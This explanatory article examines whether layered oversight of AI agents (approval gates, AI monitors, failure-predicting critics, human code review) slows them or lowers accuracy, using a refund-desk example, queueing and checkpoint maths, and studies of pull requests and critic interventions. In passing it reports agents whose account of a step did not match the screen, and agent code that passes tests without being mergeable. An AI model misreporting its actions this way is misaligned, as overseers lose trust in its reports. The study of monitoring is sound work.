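# Does layered human oversight make an AI agent worse at its task?

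## What is being supervised, by whom, and what counts as worse performance

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as running code or issuing refunds. People who run agents often add checks, such as requiring permission before a risky step, having a second AI model read the agent's work as it happens, or having a person review the finished work. An overseer is any person or AI model that does the checking. Oversight is layered when an agent's work passes through several overseers one after another.

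A layer of oversight can catch errors that would otherwise reach a customer. It can also add delays, spoil work that was going well, or lead the agent to stop and ask where it used to continue. We therefore can't say whether oversight makes an agent worse until we specify what "the agent" includes, who supervises it, and which kind of worse performance matters.

### A refund desk with three overseers

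An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, decides how much to refund, sends the money and replies to the customer. A run is one attempt at one request, from the first step to the last.

Three overseers watch the agent. An AI monitor reads each step without pausing the agent and steps in only when it detects a problem, such as a refund going to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order. A shift supervisor must approve any refund above €200 before the money moves. A compliance officer reads a sample of closed cases every Friday. She is responsible for fraud and consumer law rather than the length of the queue, so her priorities differ from the agent's task. The supervisor is a second layer because he sees what the monitor let through. The officer is a third, and part of her job is to check whether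 the supervisor reads what he approves. An intervention is anything an overseer does that changes the agent's next step (a warning, a veto, a replacement action, a takeover).

What counts as the agent here is less obvious than it looks. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agent research, argue that any reported result belongs to a configured system

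$$S = (M, H, E, U)$$

where $M$ is the language model, $H$ the harness (the software around the model, with its prompts, memory, tools and retry rules), $E$ the environment it acts on and $U$ the person or institution that delegates authority. For the shop, $E$ is the order database and the payment system, and $U$ is the shop itself, on whose behalf the supervisor approves or takes over. The customer falls outside the formula, since she bears the consequences without having delegated anything. Approval gates belong to $H$: Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, list them among the parts of a harness, next to sandboxes and permissions. Adding a gate therefore changes the system under test, even when the model stays the same.

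Three overseers is a lot for open-source software, which has the best public records. An agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, and a maintainer (one of the people who run the project) merges or rejects it. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou sorted 25,264 agent-submitted pull requests from May to July 2025. A single developer did both the reviewing and the fixing in 78.9% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026).

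### Before, during and after the action

The three overseers also act at different times. When the agent needs the supervisor's approval, it stops until he answers. The monitor works alongside the agent and causes no delay unless it intervenes. The officer reviews the work on Friday, after the money has gone out.

A monitor is useless if harm happens faster than it can react, and review is of limited use when nobody can undo the action. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer that it catches late, but a shop that has overpaid a customer may only be able to ask for the money back. All oversight also depends on the overseer being able to recognise a mistake, which Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treat as its basic requirement. They criticise arrangements in which a person ticks a box in a process that was never built to respect their judgment. Zhu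 and Cai make a similar point that having a takeover button doesn't prove that a person has effective control.

Manheim and Homewood also distinguish *control* from *oversight*, which academic and policy writers often conflate. They use *control* for operational measures that act before or during the work to prevent failures, and *oversight* for policy and governance, and for detection, repair and incentives to improve after the fact. By these definitions, the refund tool's hard cap of €500 and the supervisor's gate are control, and the Friday reading is oversight. The monitor does both, since watching is oversight and blocking a payment is control. Calling all of these oversight, as people usually do, does little harm as long as we remember that control changes the run in progress, and so can slow or spoil it. The Friday reading cannot slow a refund that went out on Tuesday, but it can affect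 later runs if the officer's findings lead the shop to change a rule.

The two authors suggest a rough measure of such an arrangement, which multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose half of all wrong refunds are large enough to reach the supervisor, he spots 60% of those, and he corrects 90% of what he spots. The gate then removes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 27% of the wrong refunds. This figure is useful but one-sided, because it leaves out the delay and any good refunds he stopped.

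### Speed, accuracy and initiative

Speed requires two measures. Elapsed time runs from the customer's message to the closed case, while human working time counts only the minutes that people spend on it. If a request reaches the supervisor's queue at ten in the evening and he spends one minute on it at nine the next morning, it adds eleven hours to elapsed time but only one minute to human working time.

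Some studies measure human working time and others measure elapsed time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave each participant eight hours of active human time to speed up a program with the help of an AI model. People working with a newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 of those hours to match what people with an older one, Opus 4.6, reached in eight. That result measures human working time, but a customer waiting for an answer would care about elapsed time. Human working time is also hard to record. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) came to distrust their own time measurements for developers who ran several agents at once, and the same problem would arise with a supervisor who has a dozen open cases.

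Accuracy is the share of tasks done correctly. Measuring it with one run per task can make an inconsistent agent look more reliable than it is. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test of agents on customer-service tasks, where systems that sometimes succeeded did much worse when they had to succeed consistently over repeated trials. For example, an agent that gets a given kind of refund right nine times in ten gets five in a row right only 59% of the time, if its errors are independent.

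Initiative is how far an agent takes useful steps nobody told it to take, without stopping to ask. The refund agent might notice that twelve complaints concern the same faulty kettle and alert the warehouse. No list of correct answers contains that step, so an accuracy score will not show whether the agent takes it. Some unrequested steps are also unwelcome. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark that Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built for Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. One of its checks is that a change touches only what it needs to. An agent that tidies up a neighbouring file loses marks, even though some maintainers would welcome the tidying. Whoever measures initiative therefore has to decide beforehand which extra steps are useful.

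### The agent alone, and the agent with its overseers

Manheim and Homewood describe a factory line with human quality control at the end. One can describe it as two parts, a machine and an inspector who corrects it, or as one system that includes the inspector. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different conclusions about performance.

In an invented example, the refund desk's agent settles 90 of 100 large requests correctly without a gate. With the gate, only 85 of its proposals are right when they reach the supervisor, perhaps because it loses track of the task while it waits. He corrects 12 of the 15 wrong ones and wrongly overturns one of the good ones, so customers get 96 correct outcomes. The desk as a whole gets six more cases right than it did without the gate, even though the agent gets five fewer right. Reviewing all 100 proposals takes the supervisor 200 minutes,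 at two minutes each.

Someone who reads only the agent's proposals will conclude that oversight does damage. Someone who reads only the outcomes will miss that the supervisor spends part of his effort repairing a problem that the gate created. It takes three numbers to see both: the agent without oversight, the agent's output under oversight before anyone corrects it, and the final result. (The six-case gain is itself a balance of runs corrected and runs spoiled, which the recovery rate and the disruption rate count separately.)

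### Why the baseline is the hard part

The first of those three numbers, the baseline, is usually missing. It is the performance of the same agent on the same tasks without the oversight under test, and an organization that has had an approval gate from the start has never measured it. Its record of approvals and refusals is easy to mistake for a measure of the agent's quality.

In software projects, whether a pull request is merged is an unreliable measure of an agent's unaided performance. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests by agents. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Of the merged requests, 15.4% had needed a reviewer's feedback or a person's edits.

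Even when agents are compared with people, a merge rate can reflect who is able to merge at least as much as it reflects the quality of the work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines five repositories in which maintainers merged 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. Part of that gap arose at review, where someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's. After approval, the two groups' requests merged at nearly the same rate (95% and 96%). The rest of the gap came from people who merged their own work without any approval, as they did with 136 of 145 unapproved requests in one project.

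Approval is also a poor measure of correctness. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of needing later fixes were 1.62 times those of human ones from the same repositories. Differences between arrangements may only reflect differences between tasks. Raida and Hou found almost equal merge rates with one reviewer (81.2%) and with several people involved (80.3%), but the single reviewers mostly handled new features and the groups mostly handled repairs, so the similar rates don't show that extra reviewers add nothing. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares the tests that agents and people write, ends with a call for the missing separation between what agents first produce and what review corrects.

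The clean solution is to run the same tasks several times with the check and several times without it, assigning cases at random. Selection can still bias the result. In METR's second experiment on developer productivity, Becker and colleagues saw more and more developers decline to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably biased the estimate of AI's benefit downwards. Oversight experiments face a similar problem because managers will most readily drop the gate for refunds they consider safe, where it has least to catch.

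A baseline measured on one model also may not hold for the model that replaces it, even a few months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of their paper that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and that they "are getting harder to measure".

### When passing the tests is not enough

Even if the shop obtains a baseline, it still needs a way to score the runs. The cheapest way is an automatic test, but that can miss the errors that review exists to catch.

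The best-known demonstration is now dated. In August 2025 METR gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which it had not seen, 38% of the time (give or take 19 points). METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found that none could go into the project as it stood. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation. The staff guessed that each of these four would take 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the time a person takes to do the whole job. That guess rests on only four submissions, the readers were not the projects' maintainers, and METR called the repair times very rough.

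The follow-up in March 2026 dealt with several of these weaknesses. METR (2026) had four active maintainers of three projects judge 296 contributions by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The contributions addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems with automatic tests. The maintainers also judged 47 human contributions that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided every model's score by that figure. A model whose work maintainers accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic tests' scores, and roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests would not have been merged. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so the study does not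 show what they could have done with a reviewer's comments. METR's list of notes to mid-November 2026 includes no newer measurement of this gap.

Automatic tests can also reject valid work. In July 2026 OpenAI pointed out that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because their writers wanted to check one particular change and not every valid solution. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmarks, now rates the set "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Such strictness probably matters little for METR's gap, because in a small check, maintainers found that the tests had rejected valid work on one issue out of 27.

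Newer benchmarks are designed to score solutions by the reviewer's standard. FrontierCode gives zero to any solution with a fault that would make a maintainer refuse to merge it. In June 2026, the best model that Lu and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks. Stronger models have appeared since, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page notes that Cognition has moved its leaderboard to version 2.0.

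The way performance is measured can decide the result of an oversight test. If the shop checks only that the refund tool returned no error, all the time the supervisor spends counts against oversight, while most of his corrections go unmeasured. If it counts a case as correct because he approved it, he is judging his own work. In a fairer test, someone who took no part in the cases would judge a sample of outcomes against the written policy, without knowing which ones had passed through the gate.

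### Three positions

People who regard oversight as a penalty on capable agents argue that a good agent is right most of the time, so most checks interrupt correct work, often at the direction of an overseer who has less information about the case than the agent. They also argue that as agents improve, overseers have fewer errors to catch but each approval takes as long as before, so human attention becomes the limit on how much the agents can do.

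Others hold that oversight saves at least as much time as it takes, because it prevents rework. A wrong refund leads to a complaint, a second case and sometimes a dispute with the bank, and a mistake at step three can ruin the next ten steps. On this view, the time a task takes should be measured until the last correction is finished, because a check looks like a loss only when measurement stops sooner.

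The remaining view is that the effect depends on the agent, the overseer and the design. Manheim and Homewood lean this way. They say a human in the loop can be useless or even harmful, but can also work well when someone has designed the role carefully and can argue that it does its job. If they are right, the same gate could help a weak agent and hinder a strong one, and the shop could learn very little about its own arrangement from an average over many others.

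## Working out how much time checks add or save

The shop can start on its own arrangement by splitting the elapsed time of a run into four parts:

$$T = T_{\text{agent}} + T_{\text{wait}} + T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{redo}}$$

Here $T_{\text{agent}}$ is the time the agent needs to run through its steps once, $T_{\text{wait}}$ is how long requests sit before the supervisor opens them, and $T_{\text{read}}$ is how long the supervisor takes to decide. $T_{\text{redo}}$ is the time spent on all the work an error causes, such as the agent repeating three steps or a clerk answering a complaint a week later. Checks add waiting and reading time, and they can save time only by reducing rework.

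To measure each part of the delay, the shop has to record when the agent asks, when the supervisor opens the case, when he decides and, after a correction, when the agent gets back to where it had stopped. A log of only the request and the decision doesn't separate waiting from reading, so the shop can't tell whether it needs a second supervisor to shorten the wait or clearer case summaries to shorten the reading.

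### How often to check a 30-step run

Suppose an agent works through 30 steps of 20 seconds each, and each step has a 3% chance of going wrong. After every $k$ steps the agent stops, and an overseer who is already at the screen spends 15 seconds checking the segment. If he finds an error, the agent repeats the whole segment and he checks it again.

One attempt at a segment takes $20k + 15$ seconds and succeeds with probability $0.97^k$, so the agent needs $1/0.97^k$ attempts on average. With $30/k$ segments in the run, the expected time in seconds is

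$$E[T] = \frac{30}{k}\cdot\frac{20k+15}{0.97^k}$$

The table breaks down this total in rounded seconds. Every total includes the 600 seconds the agent needs to go through its steps once.

| Steps between checks ($k$) | Rework | Checking | Total | Total if each check takes 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 464 | 1,083 | 9,897 |
| 5 | 99 | 105 | 804 | 2,795 |
| 10 | 214 | 61 | 875 | 2,034 |
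| 15 | 347 | 47 | 995 | 1,895 |
| 30 | 896 | 37 | 1,534 | 2,244 |

If the overseer checks after every step, the agent has almost nothing to redo, but the overseer spends nearly eight minutes checking ten minutes of work. A single check at the end takes 37 seconds, but the agent then spends 15 minutes repeating work. Checking every five steps is the quickest of these arrangements.

A run with no checks takes 600 seconds, less than any row in the table, but it is right only 40% of the time, since $0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$. Whether checks add time overall therefore depends on how long it takes to correct the other 60% of runs. Checking every five steps adds 204 seconds per run, so it saves time overall if correcting a wrong run later takes more than about 340 seconds on average. Handling a complaint and a second case could easily take longer than that.

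In the last column, the overseer is away from his desk, so nearly all of the 300 seconds is spent waiting. The best spacing between checks is now about 15 steps, and checking saves time only if a wrong run would take more than 36 minutes to repair later.

For steps of $t$ seconds, checks of $c$ seconds and a chance $p$ of error per step, the spacing that minimises the expected time is

$$k^* = \frac{-c + \sqrt{c^2 + 4tc/\lambda}}{2t}, \qquad \lambda = -\ln(1-p)$$

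This gives 4.6 steps for the 15-second check and 15.9 for the 300-second one, so when a check takes 20 times as long, the segments should be only about three and a half times as long. Segments should also be longer when the agent makes fewer errors. If the chance of error per step falls from 3% to 0.3%, the best spacing for the 15-second check rises to about 15 steps. Adding a check halfway through then saves only 14 seconds, since the run takes 659 seconds with it and 673 with only the check at the end. In this case, a more capable agent does need fewer interruptions, but the final check still matters because 9% of unchecked runs would be wrong.

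The example favors oversight because it assumes that the overseer spots every error and that the agent has the same chance of success each time it repeats a segment. An agent that has misread the returns policy will probably misread it again. The example also assumes that the agent can repeat its steps, which a refund desk can't do once it has sent the money.

### How people check an agent's work

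Repeating the whole segment is also cruder than what people do in practice. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use three agents, Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. Each person supervised five tasks: planning a trip, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the other four.

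Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One had watched an agent work for a long time towards something far from what they wanted. Checking every step was no more popular, and another participant would rather have done the job themselves than approve each move. One agent let people take over at any time, but six participants said this left them unsure when to look.

When something went wrong, people followed a pattern that Zhou and colleagues call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. The person first compares the result with what they wanted. If it looks wrong, they check the steps one at a time from the beginning until they find the first bad one. They tell the agent how to fix it, and the agent redoes everything from that step onwards. A common fault was that the agent's description of a step didn't match the screen, as when an agent reported choosing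 4 July but the calendar showed 9 July.

All 40 trials reached confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. Participants failed to identify an existing error in five trials. Some of these errors were matters of taste, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, but in three Overcooked trials the participants knew something was wrong and still couldn't find the first mistake. In two of the invoice trials, the participant downloaded the file and fixed it by hand, which was quicker than sending the agent back.

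Zhou and colleagues turned the pattern into a scheduling model. Suppose the person has approved everything up to step $i$ and the next check comes after step $j$. If each kind of action always takes the same time, the expected time still to come is

$$T[i,j] = t_{\text{confirm}} + P_{ij}\,T^*[j] + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_{im}\Big((m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + T^*[m-1]\Big)$$

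$P_{ij}$ is the probability that all steps from $i+1$ to $j$ are right, $F_{im}$ is the probability that the first error falls on step $m$, and $T^*[j]$ is the least expected time from step $j$ to the end. The sum covers every step where the first error could fall. The later that error is, the longer it takes to diagnose and the less work there is to redo. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule. A program then works backwards from the last step, which is always checked, and finds the best place for the next check from each earlier point.

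The model rests on four assumptions:

- There is a clear difference between a right and a wrong result.
- The person doesn't know the task well, and so has to review from the beginning.
- An error spoils the steps after it.
- Once someone has approved a step, all earlier steps are right too.

The second assumption doesn't hold for an experienced shift supervisor, who would go straight to the amount and the card number. Two people who knew Overcooked well skipped ahead in the same way. The model also counts only time, so it gives no extra weight to errors that lose money or are irreversible. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

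### The experiment with 48 people

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent. They computed when to check an agent that gets each step right 87.5% of the time in an eight-step shopping task, 91% in a 12-step image edit and 93% in a 16-step Overcooked task. Each person did every task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end. The two versions had different content but had the error at the same step. A seventh trial without an error kept people from expecting one every time.

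The scheduled checks cut the average completion time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54%). The reduction was 17.44% in shopping, 7.46% in image editing and 15.64% in Overcooked. People spent more time on confirmation in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to think about. Time spent on diagnosis fell by 17%, and time spent redoing work fell by 22%. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow.

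The average combines very different results, depending on when the error occurred. Scheduled checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they made the task 4.5% slower because all the earlier checks had found nothing.

Every trial in the comparison contained a planted error. At the accuracy rates that Zhou and colleagues used, between 31% and 34% of runs would contain no error, and in those runs the extra checks could only have added time. The 13.54% saving therefore applies to runs with an error, and the average over all runs would probably be lower. Real runs can also contain more than one error, which would raise the average. The accuracy rates come from agents that the team tried in 2025. When the team varied the rate in a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step at 70% accuracy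 or below, and only one check, at the end, at 99%.

Both arms of the experiment included a human check, so it can't be used to compare either with leaving the agent alone. In further simulations, with 5,000 runs for each schedule, the task took longer with too few or too many checks, as in the 30-step example, and the model's schedule did slightly better than the best random placement. Those simulations used the model's assumptions about errors and times, so they confirm its arithmetic more than its account of how people behave.

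The agent's working time made up 78% of the average 265-second trial, and the researchers had fixed it in advance at 10 or 20 seconds a step. Six trials of that length would last about 25 minutes, but the whole session reportedly lasted about 15. The participants probably did not sit through all of the working time attributed to the agent in the results. If so, the experiment is better evidence about confirmation and diagnosis than about how people tolerate waiting.

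### When one overseer serves many agents

Each participant in that experiment watched a single agent, so no agent ever waited while its overseer dealt with another. A supervisor with a dozen agents does keep them waiting, and the wait depends mostly on how much of his time is already taken. The simplest result from queueing theory gives the average wait before he opens a request as

$$W = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad \rho = rs$$

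where $s$ is the average time he spends on a request, $r$ is the rate at which requests arrive, and $\rho$ is the share of his time that they fill.

Suppose the refund supervisor needs two minutes per request. At 15 requests an hour, he is busy half the time and a request waits two minutes on average. At 24 an hour, he is busy 80% of the time and the average wait is eight minutes. The wait rises to 18 minutes at 27 requests an hour and 58 minutes at 29, although he reads each one as fast as before.

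The formula applies when requests arrive at random, a single overseer takes them in order, and reading times vary a good deal. If every request took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply. The formula doesn't cover the night, when nobody is at the desk, or account for whether the overseer still judges well near the end of a full shift.

A stopped agent sends no new requests, so the queue can't grow without limit, but the agents sit idle while they wait. If 20 agents each work for 18 minutes between requests, and each request takes the supervisor two minutes, a round of requests takes 40 minutes. Each agent is then stopped for at least 22 minutes in every 40, however well the supervisor organises his work.

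When several agents share a supervisor, checks should be further apart than they would be for one agent alone, because each check also delays the other agents. In the 30-step example, an agent that stops after every step takes up 15 of every 35 seconds of a supervisor's time, so one person can keep up with at most two such agents. With a check every five steps, the limit is seven agents, and with one every 15 steps, it is 21.

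### A company where the load per reviewer doubled

Code review offers the best field data on overseers who can't keep up. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Monthly volume had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

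Delays grew at first, as expected from the queueing formula. He and colleagues measured the time from the first saved change to the merge. The threshold for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests rose to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026 because the company was sending less of its work through human reviewers, not because they had become faster. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Among the changes that still received a human comment, the same threshold peaked near 114 hours and stayed around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume.

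The study also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and split the time into phases. After the mandate, requests with the AI label spent about 3% less time in coding than the others, but they waited about 15% longer for a first human review and took about 20% longer from that review to the merge. Overall, they took 22% longer.

Only the period before the first human review is purely waiting. The period after it includes the reviewer's reading, the author's fixes, and any hours when both were doing something else. AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret this as closer attention from reviewers, and it could be, but a reviewer with twice the load who leaves a comment and comes back a day later would produce the same numbers. The agent also doesn't have to sit idle while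 a pull request waits, since the developer can set it to work on something else.

The comparison is observational. The company decided which requests got the AI label, and it may have used AI for changes that differ in ways the adjustments did not account for. It also paid for AI tools without limits on use, so other firms may see a smaller rise in volume. Reverted changes did not become more common as human review declined, but counting them does not capture slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

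The company's experience shows why average delay is an unreliable measure of how well oversight is working, since a skipped review adds no time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures skipped review directly, in the open-source repositories of 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and that share stayed roughly level from early 2024. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, though that gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Among contributors the paper classes as fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

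Some firms skip human review on purpose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes pull requests arriving faster than reviewers can handle them across organizations, and cites the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. Another of its examples, a mid-sized company under orders to double throughput, appears to be the one that He and colleagues studied, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

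### Idle agents at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the same limit in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company said that human code review had become its constraint and called this a case of Amdahl's law. Under this law, the parts of a process that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing code takes 60% of the time from request to merge and becomes ten times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of $1/(0.4 + 0.06)$, or about 2.2.

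In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on its own workforce, which Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* says draws on usage data, employment records, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the report found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* specifies that this figure covers interactive sessions, so it leaves out agents that run by themselves.

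In an interactive session, an agent stops for approval, but also when it has finished what the person asked for or needs information, so not every stop is a delay caused by an approval gate. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports why Claude stopped to ask, using data from an earlier Anthropic study. In 35% of stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 21% it wanted test results or other diagnostic information, and in only 11% it sought approval before acting. These are shares of stops, not of minutes, but they suggest that removing every approval gate would leave most of the stops in place.

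The 80% also depends on when a session ends, because a session left open overnight adds hours of waiting that may not have delayed any work. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, so it can make sense to keep several waiting to ensure one is always ready. For the refund desk, the main thing to measure would be how long customers wait because a request is in the supervisor's queue.

How the company counts an agent's hours also makes a large difference. By August 2026, according to Financial Express, employee-directed agents were working about six times as many hours as the people directing them, and 19 times as many in research. Suppose the 80% waiting share applies to the same sessions. If the six hours include waiting, agents do 1.2 hours of actual work for each human hour. If they exclude waiting, agent sessions are open for about 30 hours for each human hour.

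Anthropic also found that sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today. In an April 2026 survey, 20% of employees said their work had shifted from doing tasks to managing Claudes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). Time in meetings rose by 20% over a year, which the company said was because decisions that one person used to make alone now had to be validated face to face.

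None of these can be used directly as $T_{\text{read}}$ in the time model. A share of sessions gives a two-minute session the same weight as a two-hour one, and someone would have to set up the agent even if nobody checked its results. A firm that wanted to know how much time its checks add or save would have to count the minutes its people spend reading and deciding, and compare them with the time the checks save on rework.

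## Testing whether interventions correct more runs than they spoil

Checks save time on rework only if they make more runs come out right. A paired test is the most direct way to measure this. The agent attempts the same tasks once without the overseer and once with it, and someone counts how many results changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The overseers in the measured studies below are all AI models, except for one monitor that follows fixed rules. Their rates don't carry over to a human supervisor, but the shop could test one the same way.

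### The two-by-two table

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic, a small AI model that reads an agent's steps and intervenes when it predicts failure. In one trial, an agent built on Qwen-3-8B answered 100 questions with and without the critic.

| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at baseline | 35 | 7 | 42 |
| Succeeds at baseline | 11 | 47 | 58 |
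| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

Seven runs went from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong, so the agent's score fell from 58 to 54. The recovery rate $r$ is 7/42, or 17%, and the disruption rate $d$ is 11/58, or 19%. If $p$ is the baseline failure rate, oversight corrects a share $p \cdot r$ of all tasks and spoils a share $(1-p) \cdot d$. The success rate therefore changes by

$$\Delta = p \cdot r - (1-p) \cdot d$$

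which is 0.07 − 0.11 = −0.04 in this trial. The change is positive only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Here the threshold is 53%, and the agent failed only 42% of the time.

Weak agents meet this threshold more easily because they have more failures to correct and fewer successes to spoil. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated $p = 0.89$, $r = 0.12$ and $d = 0.56$. The critic spoiled more than half of the runs that would have succeeded and rescued about one in eight of the others. The formula still gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points, because so few runs would have succeeded without the critic. With the same $r$ and $d$, an agent that fails 30% of the time would lose about 36 percentage points.

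A strong agent can still benefit if its overseer rarely spoils correct work. In the earlier refund example, the gate raised the number of correct outcomes from 90 to 96 in 100. If it corrected eight of the ten wrong cases and spoiled two of the 90 correct ones, then at those rates it would improve the results of any agent that fails more than 2.7% of the time.

Some published recovery rates don't measure task success. *Wink* (2026) reports a 91% recovery rate for coding agents after a single intervention, but it counts an agent as recovered once it stops the misbehaviour and makes clear progress. An agent can stop repeatedly reading the same file and still fail the task, so this rate can't serve as $r$.

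### Some results change without any overseer

An inconsistent agent may fail a task on one run and succeed on the next, even without oversight. If an overseer was present only for the second run, a paired test will count the change as a recovery.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often a failed run succeeds by chance when repeated. Gurram ran the same tasks with and without a deliberate error in the agent's first tool call, such as the wrong city or patient number. Of the 569 runs that failed without the error, 47 succeeded with it. A wrong patient number can hardly have helped, so this 8% recovery rate reflects little more than chance.

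Chance changes in the two directions cancel out on average, so they don't bias the net result, but they inflate both $r$ and $d$. The Qwen agent was right 57% of the time on average, and at least one of two runs was right on 68% of questions. If those were ordinary runs without the critic, they disagreed on about 22 questions in 100, which is more than the 18 that changed in the table above, so we can't say the critic spoiled 11 runs.

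The same problem affects the pilot's estimates. If every household task had the same 11% chance of success each time, a second run with no critic would show a recovery rate of 11% and a disruption rate of 89%. The critic may therefore account for little of the pilot's 12% recovery rate. $r$ and $d$ also change with task difficulty, so the 36-point loss illustrates the formula and is not a forecast for any real agent.

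The shop can run the unsupervised baseline twice to see how many results change by chance. Only changes beyond that number are evidence of the overseer's effect.

To judge whether a net result could itself be luck, statisticians use McNemar's test, which looks only at the tasks whose results changed. If the overseer made no difference, each such task would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 would then occur almost half the time. For a change of $\Delta$ in the success rate, when a share $\psi$ of tasks changes in either direction, the number of tasks needed is roughly

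$$N \approx \frac{7.84\,\psi}{\Delta^2}$$

An 80% chance of detecting a four-point loss at the usual 5% significance level requires about 880 tasks if 18% of results change. The same chance of detecting the refund desk's six-point gain, with 10% of results changing, requires about 220.

### A critic that predicts failure but rarely prevents it

The full study by Vasudev and colleagues at the AI company Writer covers three benchmarks and agents built on three models (Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1). HotPotQA contains questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant with web access and other tools, and ALFWorld simulates household chores.

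The critic was trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs on HotPotQA and GAIA. On tasks it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of assigning a higher risk to a randomly chosen failing example than to a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect critic 1. The 1,372 test samples came from only 21 tasks, so the 0.94 is less certain than the sample size suggests.

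The team tested two interventions, each triggered when the critic predicted failure with a probability above 60%. With *rollback*, the software undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. With a *warning*, the action went ahead, but the agent received a message that the critic had predicted failure and a request to reconsider. The team tested each intervention with and without an adjustment for the critic's overconfidence, for a total of four variants. Each run allowed up to three interventions and 15 steps.

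The table shows average success rates in percent, with the lowest and highest of the four variants.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Baseline | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7–54.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7–70.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7–38.5 |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9–14.5 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3–31.1 |
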